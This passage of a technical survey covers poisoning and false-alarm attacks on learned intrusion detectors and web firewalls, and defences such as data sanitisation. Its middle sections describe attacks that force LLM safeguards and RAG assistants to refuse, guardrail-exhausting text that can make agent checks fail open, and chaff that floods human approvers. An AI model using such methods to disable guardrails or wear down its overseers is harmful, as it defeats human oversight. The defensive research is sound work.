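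An anomaly detector that trains on unlabelled traffic is harder to attack in this way, because an added example usually makes it accept more activity, not less. There are exceptions. In the detector that Kloft and Laskov studied, a point that pulls the mean towards the attacker also pulls it away from normal events on the other side, and some of those may start to raise alarms. An attacker could also distort the threshold by adding very ordinary events. Suppose the operator sets the threshold so that it flags a share α of *n* normal events, and the attacker adds *m* events that all get low scores. If the model itself doesn't change, the false-positive rate on everyone else's activity becomes

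α (1 + *m*/*n*).

With 10,000 normal events and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the attacker would have to add 90,000 events, or 90% of the resulting data, to raise the rate to 10%. An attacker who could choose which events to delete would get the same result by removing about 910.

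## Harmless inputs crafted to raise alarms or refusals

An attacker who can't poison the training data can instead send harmless inputs that the trained detector flags. This works even on a detector that never retrains, and the attacker can choose when the false alarms start. But the attacker has to keep sending inputs to sustain the attack, because each false alarm needs at least one new input.

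### Squealing

Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001) gave an early account of this attack, which they called "squealing", in *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS*. They showed how to trigger false alarms in Snort, a signature-based intrusion detector that doesn't learn. Anyone who can read a signature can write a packet that matches it without carrying out the attack it describes. The researchers' test tool, which they did not release, could imitate almost every signature in the rule files of Snort 1.6.3, enough to trigger several hundred different alarms.

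Patton and colleagues listed several uses for such alarms. An attacker could:

- hide a real attack among many false ones
- forge the sender's address so that an innocent organisation appears to be attacking
- discredit the detector's records as evidence
- repeat a harmless pattern until the administrator learns to dismiss it, then use the same pattern in a real attack
- feed misleading data to an anomaly detector, especially while it trains, which is a form of poisoning

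Even a few false alarms a week might teach an administrator to dismiss a pattern, especially if the administrator writes a rule to suppress them.

Others were developing similar tools at the time, including Stick, which could imitate 450 attacks from random addresses within two seconds. An analyst who checks ten alarms an hour would need 45 hours to check them all. Patton and colleagues expected competent administrators to recognise a Stick attack, and considered squealing the more general and covert threat. The FBI and the US National Infrastructure Protection Center issued warnings because such tools might become public. Patton and colleagues couldn't say whether anyone was already using squealing against real targets, but they thought it highly likely to appear.

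The main proposed defence was for the detector to keep track of connections. Snort inspected each packet on its own, so it raised an alarm even when the packet belonged to no real connection. A detector that checks whether two computers have completed the opening exchange of a connection can ignore many forged packets. This check is harder with protocols that have no such exchange. It also wouldn't stop an attacker who opens a real connection and sends data that matches a detection rule, although that attacker would find it harder to forge the sender's address.

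Patton and colleagues tested only Snort. They thought anomaly detectors were probably vulnerable too, but wrote that these needed separate experiments.

### Sensor messages that look like attacks

Ahsan and Liu (2026), in *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks*, tested a related attack on learned detectors, in which the attacker tries to get harmless traffic flagged as harmful. This raises the detector's false positive rate instead of lowering its true positive rate. They argue that researchers have largely ignored the attack by assuming that attackers want harmful traffic to pass as harmless.

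The setting is an industrial network in which sensors send readings to a server using MQTT, a simple messaging protocol. The server forwards each reading to the devices subscribed to it. The attacker already controls at least one sensor, which can log in and send messages as usual. The attack is otherwise black-box, meaning the attacker doesn't know the detector's design, training data or features, only that it works from recorded network packets.

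The compromised sensor keeps sending relevant readings but changes the form of its messages, mainly their length, within what the protocol and server allow. The attacker doesn't need to query the detector or solve an optimisation problem. Ahsan and Liu don't expect this to work well against signatures, because a slightly altered harmless message rarely comes close to matching one. Squealing avoids this problem by copying the signature itself.

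The researchers set up two computers in a laboratory, one as the compromised sensor and the other as the server, to check that a real server would accept the crafted messages. They recorded 83,016 of these messages and ran them through four publicly available research detectors. All four are neural networks trained on Edge-IIoTset, a public dataset of industrial network traffic with one harmless class and 14 attack classes. Before the attack, each detector had correctly classified every ordinary message of this type.

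| Detector | Crafted messages flagged | Most common wrong label | Wrong labels given with over 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCNNBiLSTM | 80.19% | Uploading attack | 95% |
| CNN-LSTM-GRU | 100% | Password attack | 8% |
| SF-CNN-LSTM | 100% | Uploading attack | 91% |
| Hybrid CNN-LSTM | 100% | Vulnerability scan | 94% |

For three of the four detectors, ignoring low-confidence alarms wouldn't remove most of these false alarms. The hybrid detector doesn't use any features specific to MQTT, but it still flagged every message because changing a message's length also changes the packet that carries it.

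#### Why the detectors were wrong

About 20% of the harmless packets in Edge-IIoTset use MQTT, and none of the attacks do. The detectors therefore recognised ordinary MQTT messages with almost complete confidence, and small changes seemed unlikely to affect the result. But the crafted messages' feature values were about five times as far from those of ordinary MQTT messages as the real attacks' values were.

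A classifier of this kind must choose one of its 15 labels, even for a message unlike anything in its training data. In an analysis of DCNNBiLSTM, message length did the most to push the model towards the wrong label. An anomaly detector might be even easier to trigger, since it is designed to flag unfamiliar activity, but Ahsan and Liu tested only classifiers trained on labelled attacks.

The four detectors may share a weakness because they trained on the same dataset. The researchers excluded other public detectors that performed poorly on ordinary MQTT messages, and nobody replied when they asked about detectors from 15 papers that weren't public. They used only unencrypted traffic because encryption changes the packets from which the detectors take their features. The results therefore don't show how a commercial product would perform.

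The success rates also apply only to the attacker's own messages. If 1% of all messages are crafted and the detector flags 80% of those, its overall false-positive rate rises by about 0.8 percentage points. That could still be far too many alarms for the analysts to handle.

The attacker still risks discovery, because the sensor sending the harmless messages really is compromised and a thorough investigation may find the intruder. Ahsan and Liu suggest that an attacker with several devices could use different ones for false alarms and real attacks. The attacker might then lose a device to the investigation without revealing the others.

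#### The simulated delay

Ahsan and Liu simulated a security team rather than observing real analysts. The simulated team takes exactly 30 seconds to investigate each alert, so it can handle 120 an hour, and it receives between 115 and 119 an hour. False alarms made up between 0.8% and 16% of the alerts. Ahsan and Liu report that these false alarms increased the wait for genuine alerts from 56.37 to 154.32 seconds in a one-hour simulation, and from 9.49 to 11.41 hours in a one-day simulation. The abstract's claim of a delay of up to two hours seems to come from the increase in the one-day simulation.

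The paper describes its daily figures both as an average wait and as the total wait of all genuine alerts, so it is unclear what they measure. Standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about ten minutes for a team that can handle 120 alerts an hour and receives 117, so 9.49 hours is much too long to be an average. It also seems too short to be a total, because it comes to only about 12 seconds for each of the roughly 2,800 alerts in a day.

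The simulation also keeps the total number of alerts the same. As the paper describes it, false alarms replace some of the genuine ones, so the team's workload doesn't grow, whereas in a real flood they would add to it.

The paper's assumptions imply far more false alarms than it simulates. It assumes a network of 50,000 devices that each send one message a second. If 1% of them sent crafted messages and the detector flagged 80% of those messages, it would raise 400 false alarms every second, more than the team could check in three hours. The simulation treats the resulting 0.8% as a share of the team's alerts, but it is a share of the messages. A team that combined all the alarms from each device would still have 500 incidents to investigate, which would take more than four hours. The real delay therefore depends mostly on how the team groups its alarms, which the simulation doesn't include.

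#### Retraining on the crafted messages

An operator who recognises the attack can add crafted messages labelled "harmless" to the training data and retrain the detector. Ahsan and Liu tried this with 5, 10 and 25 crafted messages for every 100 ordinary MQTT messages. Even 5 per 100 was enough for the retrained detectors to classify the crafted messages correctly.

However, retraining made the detectors worse at identifying some real attacks. The table shows DCNNBiLSTM's results on the original test data after retraining with ten crafted messages per 100 ordinary ones. The last two columns show how often the detector was right when it used each label.

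| Type of traffic | Correctly identified, before | Correctly identified, after | Label correct, before | Label correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SQL injection | 92% | 19% | 45% | 63% |
| Port scanning | 51% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| Uploading attack | 46% | 37% | 67% | 61% |
| Password attack | 14% | 89% | 90% | 44% |

SQL injection inserts database commands into a website's input, and port scanning looks for services that a computer exposes to the network. Overall accuracy fell only from 95% to 94%, mainly because 71% of the test data was harmless traffic, which the detector still recognised.

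The side effects are possible because one network separates all 15 classes, so training it to accept the crafted messages changes parameters that it also uses to tell attacks apart. Some of those distinctions were already weak. Before retraining, the detector labelled 7,761 of 9,987 password attacks as SQL injection. Afterwards it made the opposite mistake, labelling about 73% of SQL injections as password attacks. The share of port scans it mistook for a type of denial-of-service attack also rose, from about half to practically all.

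Ahsan and Liu doubt that a shortage of examples explains the failure on port scans, because four other attack classes had even fewer examples and didn't disappear in this way. The crafted messages may not be the only cause, because a neural network can draw close distinctions differently each time it is trained. A fair test would compare this detector with one retrained without crafted messages.

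Most of these errors confuse one attack with another, so the detector would still raise an alarm. The wrong label could lead analysts to respond badly, but this is less serious than missing the attack. The hybrid detector's overall accuracy fell much further, from about 97% to 52% even with the fewest crafted messages, so replacing it with the retrained version would do more damage than many attacks. The drop is perhaps this large because the detector uses only 18 features.

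### Chaff data and human review

The American non-profit MITRE lists this type of attack in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, as *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* (AML.T0046). The attacker sends data that increases the number of detections, so that analysts waste time reviewing and correcting the system's mistakes.

The entry also covers AI agents, programs that use an AI model to do tasks such as sending e-mails or changing files. An attacker can make an agent produce too many minor events to audit, or too many actions that need a person's approval. For example, reviewing 400 approval requests a day at one minute each would take nearly seven hours. The reviewer might start approving them without reading, or the owner might remove the approval step. Either response would help an attacker who later got the agent to do something harmful, much as raising a detector's threshold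 helps an intruder.

A neighbouring entry, MITRE's *Erode AI Model Integrity*, describes attackers who use adversarial inputs to make a model perform worse, so that its owners lose confidence in it over time. The owners then spend money on repairs and do by hand the work they had meant to automate. A long series of false alarms could waste analysts' time immediately and eventually reduce confidence in the detector.

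MITRE created the chaff-data entry in 2021 and last revised it in May 2026. It rates the technique "Feasible", while many other entries are rated "Demonstrated" or "Realized". This rating fits the published evidence. Researchers have triggered the alarms in laboratories, but there seems to be no well-documented case of anyone using harmless inputs to overload the analysts behind a learned detector, and such a case would be hard to recognise.

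### Requests that a safety filter refuses

Large language models, which power chatbots and many AI agents, usually have safeguards against dangerous requests. Developers can train the model to refuse them, or add a guardrail, a separate system that checks the model's inputs and outputs. A guardrail is often a language model too. In either case, a false positive is a legitimate request that the system refuses.

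Most research on attacking these safeguards concerns jailbreaks, which get a model to answer a request it should refuse. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, a study first released in 2024, looked at the reverse. Many programs that use a language model insert the user's request *u* into a template *t*, a fixed piece of text with instructions for the model. The attacker replaces the template with an altered version *t*′ so that

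*f*(*u* + *t*) = 0 but *f*(*u* + *t*′) = 1,

where *f* is 1 if the safeguard considers the text unsafe. The attacker wants this to happen for every harmless request, whatever the user asks.

To find the alteration, the researchers started with text that the safeguard would certainly flag. They repeatedly changed or deleted parts of it, keeping versions that still caused refusals but were shorter and less obviously dangerous. An attacker with full access to the safeguard can calculate which changes are likely to help, while one who can only send requests and read the answers has to rely on trial and error.

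The table shows the results when the added text came after the user's request. The requests included general questions, mathematics, programming and reading comprehension.

| Safeguard | Attacker's access | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a guardrail from Meta | Full | 98.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Queries only | 85.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | Queries only | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | Queries only | 15.5% |
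| GPT-4o | None, using text designed for Llama Guard 3 | 0.7% |

The full-access attack on Llama Guard 3 needed about 40 characters of inserted text on average. It remained almost as successful when the researchers barred it from using a list of toxic words. Placing the text at a random point in the request reduced the success rate to 83.5%, and longer requests were harder to block. Llama Guard 3 was more vulnerable to forced refusals than the first version of Llama Guard, with a success rate 20.4% higher.

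GPT-4o was much more resistant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its reasoning made it less sensitive to meaningless text, but they did not test this explanation. In a separate training-time attack, they used 20 examples to make GPT-3.5 refuse 77.8% of requests containing an innocent-looking trigger sentence. The same method succeeded on only 12.5% of requests to GPT-4o.

The researchers also tried two existing jailbreak defences on the open models. One randomly changes the request, and the other adds text designed to counteract the attack. Both made forced refusals less common, but they made the safeguards much less accurate even when there was no attack. The detection rate for unsafe requests fell below 30%, and the false-positive rate rose above 10%, so either defence would itself cause some of the refusals the attacker wanted.

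The attacker needs access to the victim's template, perhaps by exploiting a software vulnerability or persuading the user to download a malicious template. They could use that access to break the program, but the researchers argue that refusals are harder to trace. If the user finds and deletes the added text, the safeguard will work as before.

### Documents that make an assistant refuse

Some assistants use retrieval-augmented generation. A retriever searches a collection for the few documents most similar to the user's question, and a language model answers using both the question and those documents. If outsiders can add to the collection, for instance by posting reviews or editing a public website, an attacker can affect the answers without access to the user's computer.

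In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) studied an attacker who adds a single document to the collection an AI assistant searches, to stop it from answering one question. A business might do this to keep bad reviews out of an automatic summary. The attacker knows the exact question and can query the assistant repeatedly, but doesn't know which models it uses and can't change anyone else's documents.

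The planted document begins with the question, so the retriever will find it. The attacker then replaces words in the rest of the document at random, one position at a time, and keeps the changes that bring the assistant's answer closer to a refusal. The attack took 160 rounds on average, with up to 32 replacements tested in each round, so limiting repeated questions would slow it.

The researchers tested six small and medium-sized open models on 100 questions from each of two public datasets. The attack blocked 28% to 73% of the questions that the assistant had answered before, depending on the models, the dataset and the type of refusal. The retriever never selected a planted document for another question in the test, so other users would notice nothing.

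Some of these refusals are false safety warnings, but in others the assistant wrongly said that it lacked enough information. Either way, the user gets no answer, and the reply doesn't look suspicious because language models often decline to answer. Users also can't check a refusal against the facts as they could a false statement.

Models with higher scores on an existing safety benchmark were more vulnerable to the attack. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the benchmark partly rewards reluctance to answer, which the attack exploits. They argue that resistance to forced refusals should count as a separate safety property. A developer who measures only how often a model blocks dangerous requests may make the model easier to disable.

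Documents designed for one model rarely worked on another, with success rates between 0% and 19% among the six open models. A small test on larger commercial models used ten questions and documents designed separately for each model. The documents blocked three questions on GPT-4o mini, three on Gemini 1.5 Flash and one on GPT-4o, but ten questions are too few to rank the models.

In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) found a simpler method that doesn't require querying the assistant. Their planted documents contain a request that a safety-trained model will almost certainly refuse, worded so that the model responds to it instead of to the user's question. The model therefore refuses even though the user asked something harmless. The table shows the share of target questions that three of the eight models tested no longer answered.

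| Question set | Llama 2 (7B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 97% | 95% | 79% |
| Natural Questions | 69% | 69% | 25% |
| MS-MARCO | 58% | 45% | 25% |

These figures are for an attacker who doesn't know how the retriever works and plants one document for each question. For HotpotQA, this meant planting 4,232 documents, about 0.08% of the collection. An attacker who knows the retriever can group similar questions and write one document for each group. This took fewer documents but usually blocked fewer questions.

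Suo and colleagues tested several defences, including rewording questions, removing duplicate documents and filtering out unnatural text, and found some of them insufficient. The attack works because the model treats a prohibited request in a document as the user's own. An assistant that checked each document separately could discard the planted one and answer from the rest. But a filter that often discards harmless documents would leave the assistant with fewer documents to draw on.

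All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages don't describe today's assistants. The researchers used public datasets and their own test systems, and none of the three studies reports a real attack of this kind on a working service.

### Guardrails that run out of time

More recent work examines guardrails for AI agents, which check what an agent reads or plans to do. Some of these guardrails reason step by step before they decide, so an attacker can disable them without causing a wrong decision. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes an attack that places text in material an agent will fetch, such as a web page. The text imitates the structure of the guardrail's analysis and makes the guardrail reason for much longer.

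When guardrails were tested on their own, the attack increased the amount of text they processed or produced to between 13 and 63 times the normal amount. In complete systems, including agents that browse the web, operate a computer or write code, it made guardrails up to 148 times slower. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent or to the guardrail's parameters. Text designed using one open model worked on eight guardrail models, unlike the documents that Shafran and colleagues designed to block questions.

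Several agents often share one guardrail, so a single document can delay agents that never read it. The operator must then decide what the system does when a check times out. If it blocks the action, legitimate work stops, just as it would after a false positive. If it allows the action (known as failing open), the attacker also gets past the guardrail. *From Shield to Target* reports that the attack could bypass safety checks in this way, and that existing defences gave only limited relief. It recommends guardrails with a fixed limit on the resources each check can use. A limit would protect the other agents from the delay, but the operator would still have to choose whether to block or allow actions whose checks reach it.

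## Filtering the training data, and how a filter can starve the learner

Owners who suspect that someone is poisoning their detector can try to remove the bad examples before training, which is called sanitisation. This can work well against crude attacks, but no filter identifies poison perfectly. A strict filter can reject so many harmless examples that the detector has too few normal ones to learn from, even when nobody is attacking it.

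### Ways of finding suspect examples

#### Voting

According to Kloft and Laskov, Cretu and colleagues showed in 2008 that a detector's owner can use voting among models to remove small amounts of attack traffic that entered the training data by accident. The owner divides the data into slices, such as one per day, and trains a small model on each. The owner then runs the data through all the models and discards examples that too many of them flag. A short attack appears in only one or two slices, so the models trained on the other slices should flag it.

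This assumes that attacks are brief and that normal activity occurs in most slices. An attacker who repeats the same pattern every day gets it into every slice, so all of the models may fail to flag it. A 2009 extension uses older small models to clean the data for the newest one. Kloft and Laskov point out that an attacker who knows the older models can send points that all of them accept.

Under voting, a rare harmless event can also look like a short attack. For example, a monthly backup appears in only one of 30 daily slices, so the models trained on the other 29 may all flag it.

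#### Testing each example's effect

Nelson and colleagues, who attacked SpamBayes in 2008, also proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). The owner trains the spam filter with and without a new message and compares the two versions on a separate set of test messages. If the new message causes noticeably more errors, the owner rejects it.

A message that contains a whole dictionary does a lot of damage by itself, so RONI will probably catch it. But RONI measures damage only to the kinds of mail in the test set. An attack on one expected message, such as a competitor's bid, hardly affects other mail, and the bid can't be in the test set because it hasn't arrived yet. RONI can also miss poison that spreads its effect over many messages, because with 50 test messages, the smallest change the owner can measure is one message, or 2 percentage points.

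Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021) add in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* that the method is slow, because 1,000 examples require 1,000 rounds of training. It can also overfit when the dataset is small compared with the number of features.

#### Removing outliers

Other filters discard examples that don't fit with those around them. One rejects an example if more than 60% of its ten nearest neighbours share a label different from its own. Another rejects examples that lie too far from trusted examples of the same class. If the cutoff is the distance within which 95% of the trusted examples fall, the filter will reject about 5% of harmless data by design.

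Both filters need a meaningful measure of distance, which is hard to find when examples have many features. They also miss poison that lies close to normal data, such as points just inside the boundary of an anomaly detector.

#### Trimmed losses and robust statistics

A trainer can also ignore the examples that the model fits worst:

min over θ and *S*: Σ ℓ(*f*_θ(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*) over *i* in *S*, where |*S*| = (1 − β)*n*.

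Here *S* is the set of examples the trainer keeps, and β is the share of the data the trainer expects to be poisoned. The trainer fits the model, keeps the examples with the smallest losses, refits the model and repeats. If β is too low, poisoned examples remain in the training set. If β is 10% and there is no attack, the trainer throws away 10% of the clean data. Müller and colleagues consider a related method for logistic regression to be infeasible in practice because it works well only when the trainer knows what share of the data is poisoned.

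Trimming also fails when the model fits the poison easily. The messages used to attack SpamBayes really are spam. A filter trained on them labels them correctly, so their loss is low and they stay in the data.

Robust statistics limit the influence of extreme values without removing any data. Suppose a server has 20 failed logins on each of nine days and an attacker causes 1,000 on the tenth. The mean rises from 20 to 118, but the median stays at 20. The median resists extreme values as long as they make up less than half of the data, but it also fails to reflect harmless values that are uncommon. If employees cause 200 failed logins on the first of every month, when their passwords expire, the median still reflects only the other days.

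Barreno and colleagues suggested in 2006 that the owner could penalise complicated models or build in prior knowledge about the data. Both methods reduce an attacker's influence on the model, but they also reduce the influence of legitimate data, so the detector adapts less well to the network it protects. The researchers described their proposals as speculative and did not test them.

### An experiment on denial-of-service poisoning

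Müller and colleagues wanted a filter that needs neither trusted data nor an estimate of the amount of poison. It works in four steps:

1. Train a model on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each training example, use the model to calculate the probability of the label the example already has.
3. Sort the examples by this probability and find the point where it rises most steeply.
4. Discard the examples below that point, retrain the model and repeat.

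If most of the data is clean, the model should learn enough from it to give mislabelled examples a low probability. Training has to stop early, because a model that fits every example would fit the mislabelled ones too.

The researchers tested the filter on seven small datasets, including handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and features of spam messages. Each training set had 100 to 300 examples, and the attacker added up to 10% poison. The simpler attack gave the poisoned examples wrong labels, and the stronger one also adjusted their features to increase the model's error as much as possible. With 10% poison, the simpler attack reduced a small neural network's average accuracy from 96% to 90%, and the stronger one reduced it to 88%.

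The table compares the new filter with three existing ones against the stronger attack, again with 10% poison. Müller and colleagues call these figures false-positive and false-negative rates, but they make sense only as shares of the whole training set.

| Filter | Harmless examples discarded | Poisoned examples left in |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 3.1% | 1.8% |
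| Distance within each class | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Local density within each class | 3.7% | 3.1% |

The new filter therefore missed about 22% of the poison. It discarded the fewest harmless examples, but the nearest-neighbour filter left slightly less poison in. The last two filters are designed to use a small amount of trusted data, which the new filter doesn't need.

Average accuracy recovered from 89% to 94% with the new filter. The filter did worst on the spam dataset, where more than half of the poison stayed in and accuracy rose only from 81% to 84%, compared with 88% before the attack.

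Even with no poison in the data, the filter discarded 1.9% of it on average, because there is always a steepest rise somewhere. Average accuracy fell by only about one point, but the paper doesn't break down the discarded examples by type, so it doesn't show whether the filter removed far more than 1.9% of one kind of harmless example.

Müller and colleagues expect their method to work less well when classes differ greatly in size, as they usually do in intrusion detection. Both attacks also used wrong labels, and the filter depends on finding labels that don't match the features. It would probably miss the SpamBayes attack, which uses correct labels, although the paper cites that attack as an example of the problem.

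### A detector that updates itself

Kloft and Laskov worked out how far an attacker can push a detector that learns online. Their centroid detector, introduced earlier, flags any point farther than a radius *r* from the mean **c** of its *n* training examples. When it accepts a new point **x**, it drops an old one, **x**_old, and the mean becomes

**c**′ = **c** + (1/*n*)(**x** − **x**_old).

The detector may drop the oldest point, a random point or the point nearest to the new one. In the simplest version, it stores only the mean **c** and uses it in place of **x**_old.

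#### Full control of the traffic

Suppose that all the new data comes from the attacker, who knows the current mean. The best attack point lies exactly one radius from the mean, in the direction of the planned intrusion. In the simplest version, each such point moves the mean by *r*/*n*. After *i* points, the mean has moved by

*D* = *i*/*n*

radii. If the detector never drops old examples, each new point counts for less than the one before, and *D* is at most ln(1 + *i*/*n*). The table shows roughly how many points the attacker needs when the detector starts with 1,000 examples.

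| Distance the mean has to move | Detector keeps 1,000 examples | Detector keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 radii | 500 | 650 |
| 2 radii | 2,000 | 6,400 |
| 5 radii | 5,000 | 147,000 |

Keeping every training example means a long attack takes a great deal of effort, but the detector also adapts more and more slowly to harmless changes in the network. Kloft and Laskov suggest keeping a large but limited number of examples as a compromise.

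Another test of the attack used web requests recorded at a German research institute, with 20 real exploits as the planned intrusions. The detector had 250 training examples, and each new point replaced the example nearest to it. The attacker succeeded after replacing between 2% and 35% of the examples.

#### Limited control

An attacker usually supplies only a share ν of the new data. Harmless points are centred on the original mean, so they pull the detector back towards it. The expected movement at each step, in radii, is

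(1/*n*)(ν − (1 − ν)*D*).

The first term is the attacker's pull on the mean, and the second is the pull of the harmless data, which gets stronger as the mean moves away from that data. The two terms cancel when *D* = ν/(1 − ν). An attacker with 5% of the traffic can therefore move the mean by about 0.05 radii on average, and one with 20% by 0.25, however long the attack lasts.

In the Kloft and Laskov experiments, the exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the detector's boundary. By this formula, the attacker must supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. A simulation with the most distant exploit agreed closely, as the attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. Supplying that much traffic would be harder on a busy website than on a quiet one.

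#### The cap on false positives

The formula for limited control assumes that the detector accepts every harmless point. In practice, as the mean moves, the detector flags harmless points that are now too far from the mean and stops learning from them, so it loses the examples that would have pulled the mean back.

Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cap, α, on the false-positive rate. If the rate exceeds α, the detector returns to a safe earlier state. The expected movement is then at most

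(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

With 5% of the traffic and a cap of 0.5%, this limit is 0.058 radii, slightly more than the 0.053 in the simpler analysis. With a cap of 10%, the limit is 0.17 radii.

The researchers considered a cap of 0.5% reasonable for a detector that starts with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They warned that too low a cap would switch off updates almost permanently and that too high a cap could let an attack go unnoticed.

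#### An attacker who wants learning to stop

In this analysis, exceeding the cap means the attack has failed. The detector then loads its safe state and, according to the 2010 version of the paper, stops online updates for a time. An attacker who wants the detector to stop learning would see this as success. Kloft and Laskov did not test such an attacker, so what follows is an inference from their design.

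Suppose a detector receives 10,000 harmless events a day and raises ten false alarms. With a cap of 0.5%, another 41 harmless inputs that raise alarms would stop the updates. The number grows in proportion to the traffic, so a network with a million events a day would need about 4,000.

Whether these inputs count depends on how the owner measures the false-positive rate. In their experiments, Kloft and Laskov measured it on a separate set of harmless requests, which an attacker can't add to at run time. For real systems, they suggest storing training data for a period such as 24 hours to get a reliable estimate. An attacker might be able to add inputs to that data, or raise any count of alarms that analysts have dismissed.

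Once updates stop, drift could prevent them from resuming. In the earlier example of a detector that no longer retrains, new harmless activity raised the false-positive rate by 0.5 percentage points each month. A detector that started at 0.1% would reach 0.6% after a month, exceeding the cap even if the attacker had left. If updates resume only when the rate falls below the cap, they may never resume. Loading an older model would make this worse. The owner could avoid the problem by having someone check a batch of recent data and approve it for training.

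### What a low rejection rate can hide

Barreno and colleagues advised in 2006 that, as an adversary gains control over more of the data, the learner's best strategy is to ignore data that may be tainted, because trusting it gives the adversary a chance to attack. But when the owner can't distinguish tainted data from unusual data, a filter that follows this advice also removes harmless activity that the detector needs to learn.

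Suppose a company trains an anomaly detector on 10,000 harmless events, of which 5% come from its night staff. A filter trained mostly on daytime activity would classify their work as unusual.

| | Events before filtering | Events rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day staff | 9,500 | 0 | 0% |
| Night staff | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

An owner who looks only at the total might consider this a cautious filter. Yet the night staff have lost 40% of their examples.

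Losing these events can also lower the alarm threshold. Suppose the 200 rejected events had the highest anomaly scores, and the owner sets the threshold to flag 1% of the remaining 9,800. Future events like the rejected ones will all score above it. The overall false-positive rate will be about 3% instead of 1%, and at least 40% of the night staff's activity will raise alarms, even if the model doesn't change. If the owner sets the threshold on the unfiltered data instead, the overall rate stays at 1%, but all 100 false alarms per 10,000 events will come from the night staff, and 20% of their activity will still be flagged.

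Retraining could make the problem worse. A model with fewer examples of night work may give the next night's events higher scores, and a filter that uses those scores will reject more of them.

An attacker might also cause these rejections deliberately. If a filter removes everything that resembles a known attack, the attacker could send obvious attacks that share features with the night staff's traffic. The filter would correctly remove the attacks but might also remove the staff's harmless events. This is another inference, and none of the experiments described here tests it.

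Owners can reduce the risk by counting rejections separately for each group and by keeping rejected examples for review. An analyst who checks ten events an hour would need 20 hours to check all 200 rejected examples. A random sample of 20 would take two hours and show that the filter was rejecting the night staff's work.

### Learning firewall rules from live traffic

*WAPP* (September 2026) shows how much harm filtering can do. It describes a system that learns rules for a web application firewall, which checks requests before they reach a website. For each form field, the system learns what legitimate values look like, and the firewall blocks everything else. The researchers tested it on three applications in a laboratory, using artificial traffic.

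Without a filter, very little poison made the firewall accept attacks. For a username field with 990 harmless training records, the learned rule blocked all ten test attacks when the data was clean. With 0.2% poison, or about two records, it let through 17% of them on average. With 0.5% it let through half, and with 1% it let through all ten. The poison caused no false alarms on the test usernames, so a cap on the false-positive rate would not have revealed the poisoning.

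#### The trust filter

WAPP's filter needs no clean data to start with. It uses several signs that traffic is trustworthy:

- It drops requests that the existing firewall flagged or the application did not answer successfully, and ignores sources with repeated flags.
- It learns a rule for a page only after at least 50 requests from at least 50 addresses, spread over at least 12 hours.
- It allows a special character in a field only if the character appears in at least 90% of the observed values.

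There is also an optional limit on the number of requests from each address, but it made no difference in the tests.

On a dataset with 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned records, 8 of the 11 rules learned without filtering accepted at least one attack. With the full filter, one in nine did. The study's resilience score, which combines this measure with the share of attacks that got through, rose from 53% to 90%. An older method for learning normal web requests scored 62%.

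The firewall blocked only 2.2% of legitimate requests in this test, but those requests didn't include free text with punctuation. The paper doesn't report how many of the 1,080 clean records the filter discarded.

#### The cost in blocked requests

The results were much worse when the researchers returned to the username field and a comment field. The table compares unfiltered learning with the complete defence.

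| Field | Attacks admitted with 1% poison, no defence | Attacks admitted with defence | Legitimate values blocked, no defence | Legitimate values blocked with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Username | 100% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Comment | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The defence admitted no attacks even with 10% poisoned data, but it made both fields practically unusable. The test sets were small (the 80% is 12 of 15 usernames). In a separate test with 50 comments, unfiltered learning already blocked 26% of the comments.

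Most of the damage came from the 90% rule for special characters. Full stops appeared in 73% of legitimate comments and commas in 47%, so the firewall accepted neither. It blocked the comment "Great product, arrived on time!" because of the comma and the exclamation mark. The rule also contributed most to the defence, as it was the only one of the seven signals whose removal lowered the resilience score, from 90% to 77%.

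The researchers tried lower limits with a more realistic set of 43 usernames and 13 genuine attacks.

| Share of usernames that must contain a character | Legitimate usernames blocked | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 70% or 45% | 28 of 43 | 13 of 13 |
| 20% | 13 of 43 | 13 of 13 |
| 10% | 0 of 43 | 13 of 13 |

A 10% limit looks best here, though it also admitted two harmless test inputs meant to probe the rule's boundaries, and it would be easier to poison than a 90% limit. In another test, an attacker used 60 addresses over more than 12 hours to try to teach the firewall a forbidden character. The character appeared in up to 50% of the values, so the attack failed against the 90% limit but would have passed a 10% limit.

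Rules that a language model wrote from the same filtered data blocked none of 50 legitimate usernames, while the standard method's rules blocked 38. Both sets of rules stopped all ten attacks on that field. For comments, the language model's rules blocked 26% of legitimate values, compared with 78% for the standard method, but let through two of ten attacks. The researchers kept the standard method because it costs nothing to run and usually also restricts which fields a request may contain. They suggest using the language model to propose characters for a person to approve.

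The other trust signals could also deprive the system of data, although *WAPP* doesn't test this. A page that only 20 people use may never get requests from 50 addresses, so the system would never learn a rule for it. Many employees may also share one internet address. If an attacker among them triggers enough flags, the filter could ignore all requests from that address.

### Limiting the damage from a bad update

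Filtering will sometimes fail, so owners also need to catch a bad model before it does much harm and have a replacement ready.

#### A trusted reference set

Barreno and colleagues proposed testing a retrained detector on known intrusions, variants of them and random points similar to them. Unusually many misses could be a sign of poisoning. The test set also needs harmless examples, including some from small groups, to catch an availability attack. In a random set of 1,000 harmless events, the night staff would contribute about 50, enough to reveal a 40% false-positive rate. A backup job that makes up 0.1% of events would appear only once on average, so the owner should add more examples of it.

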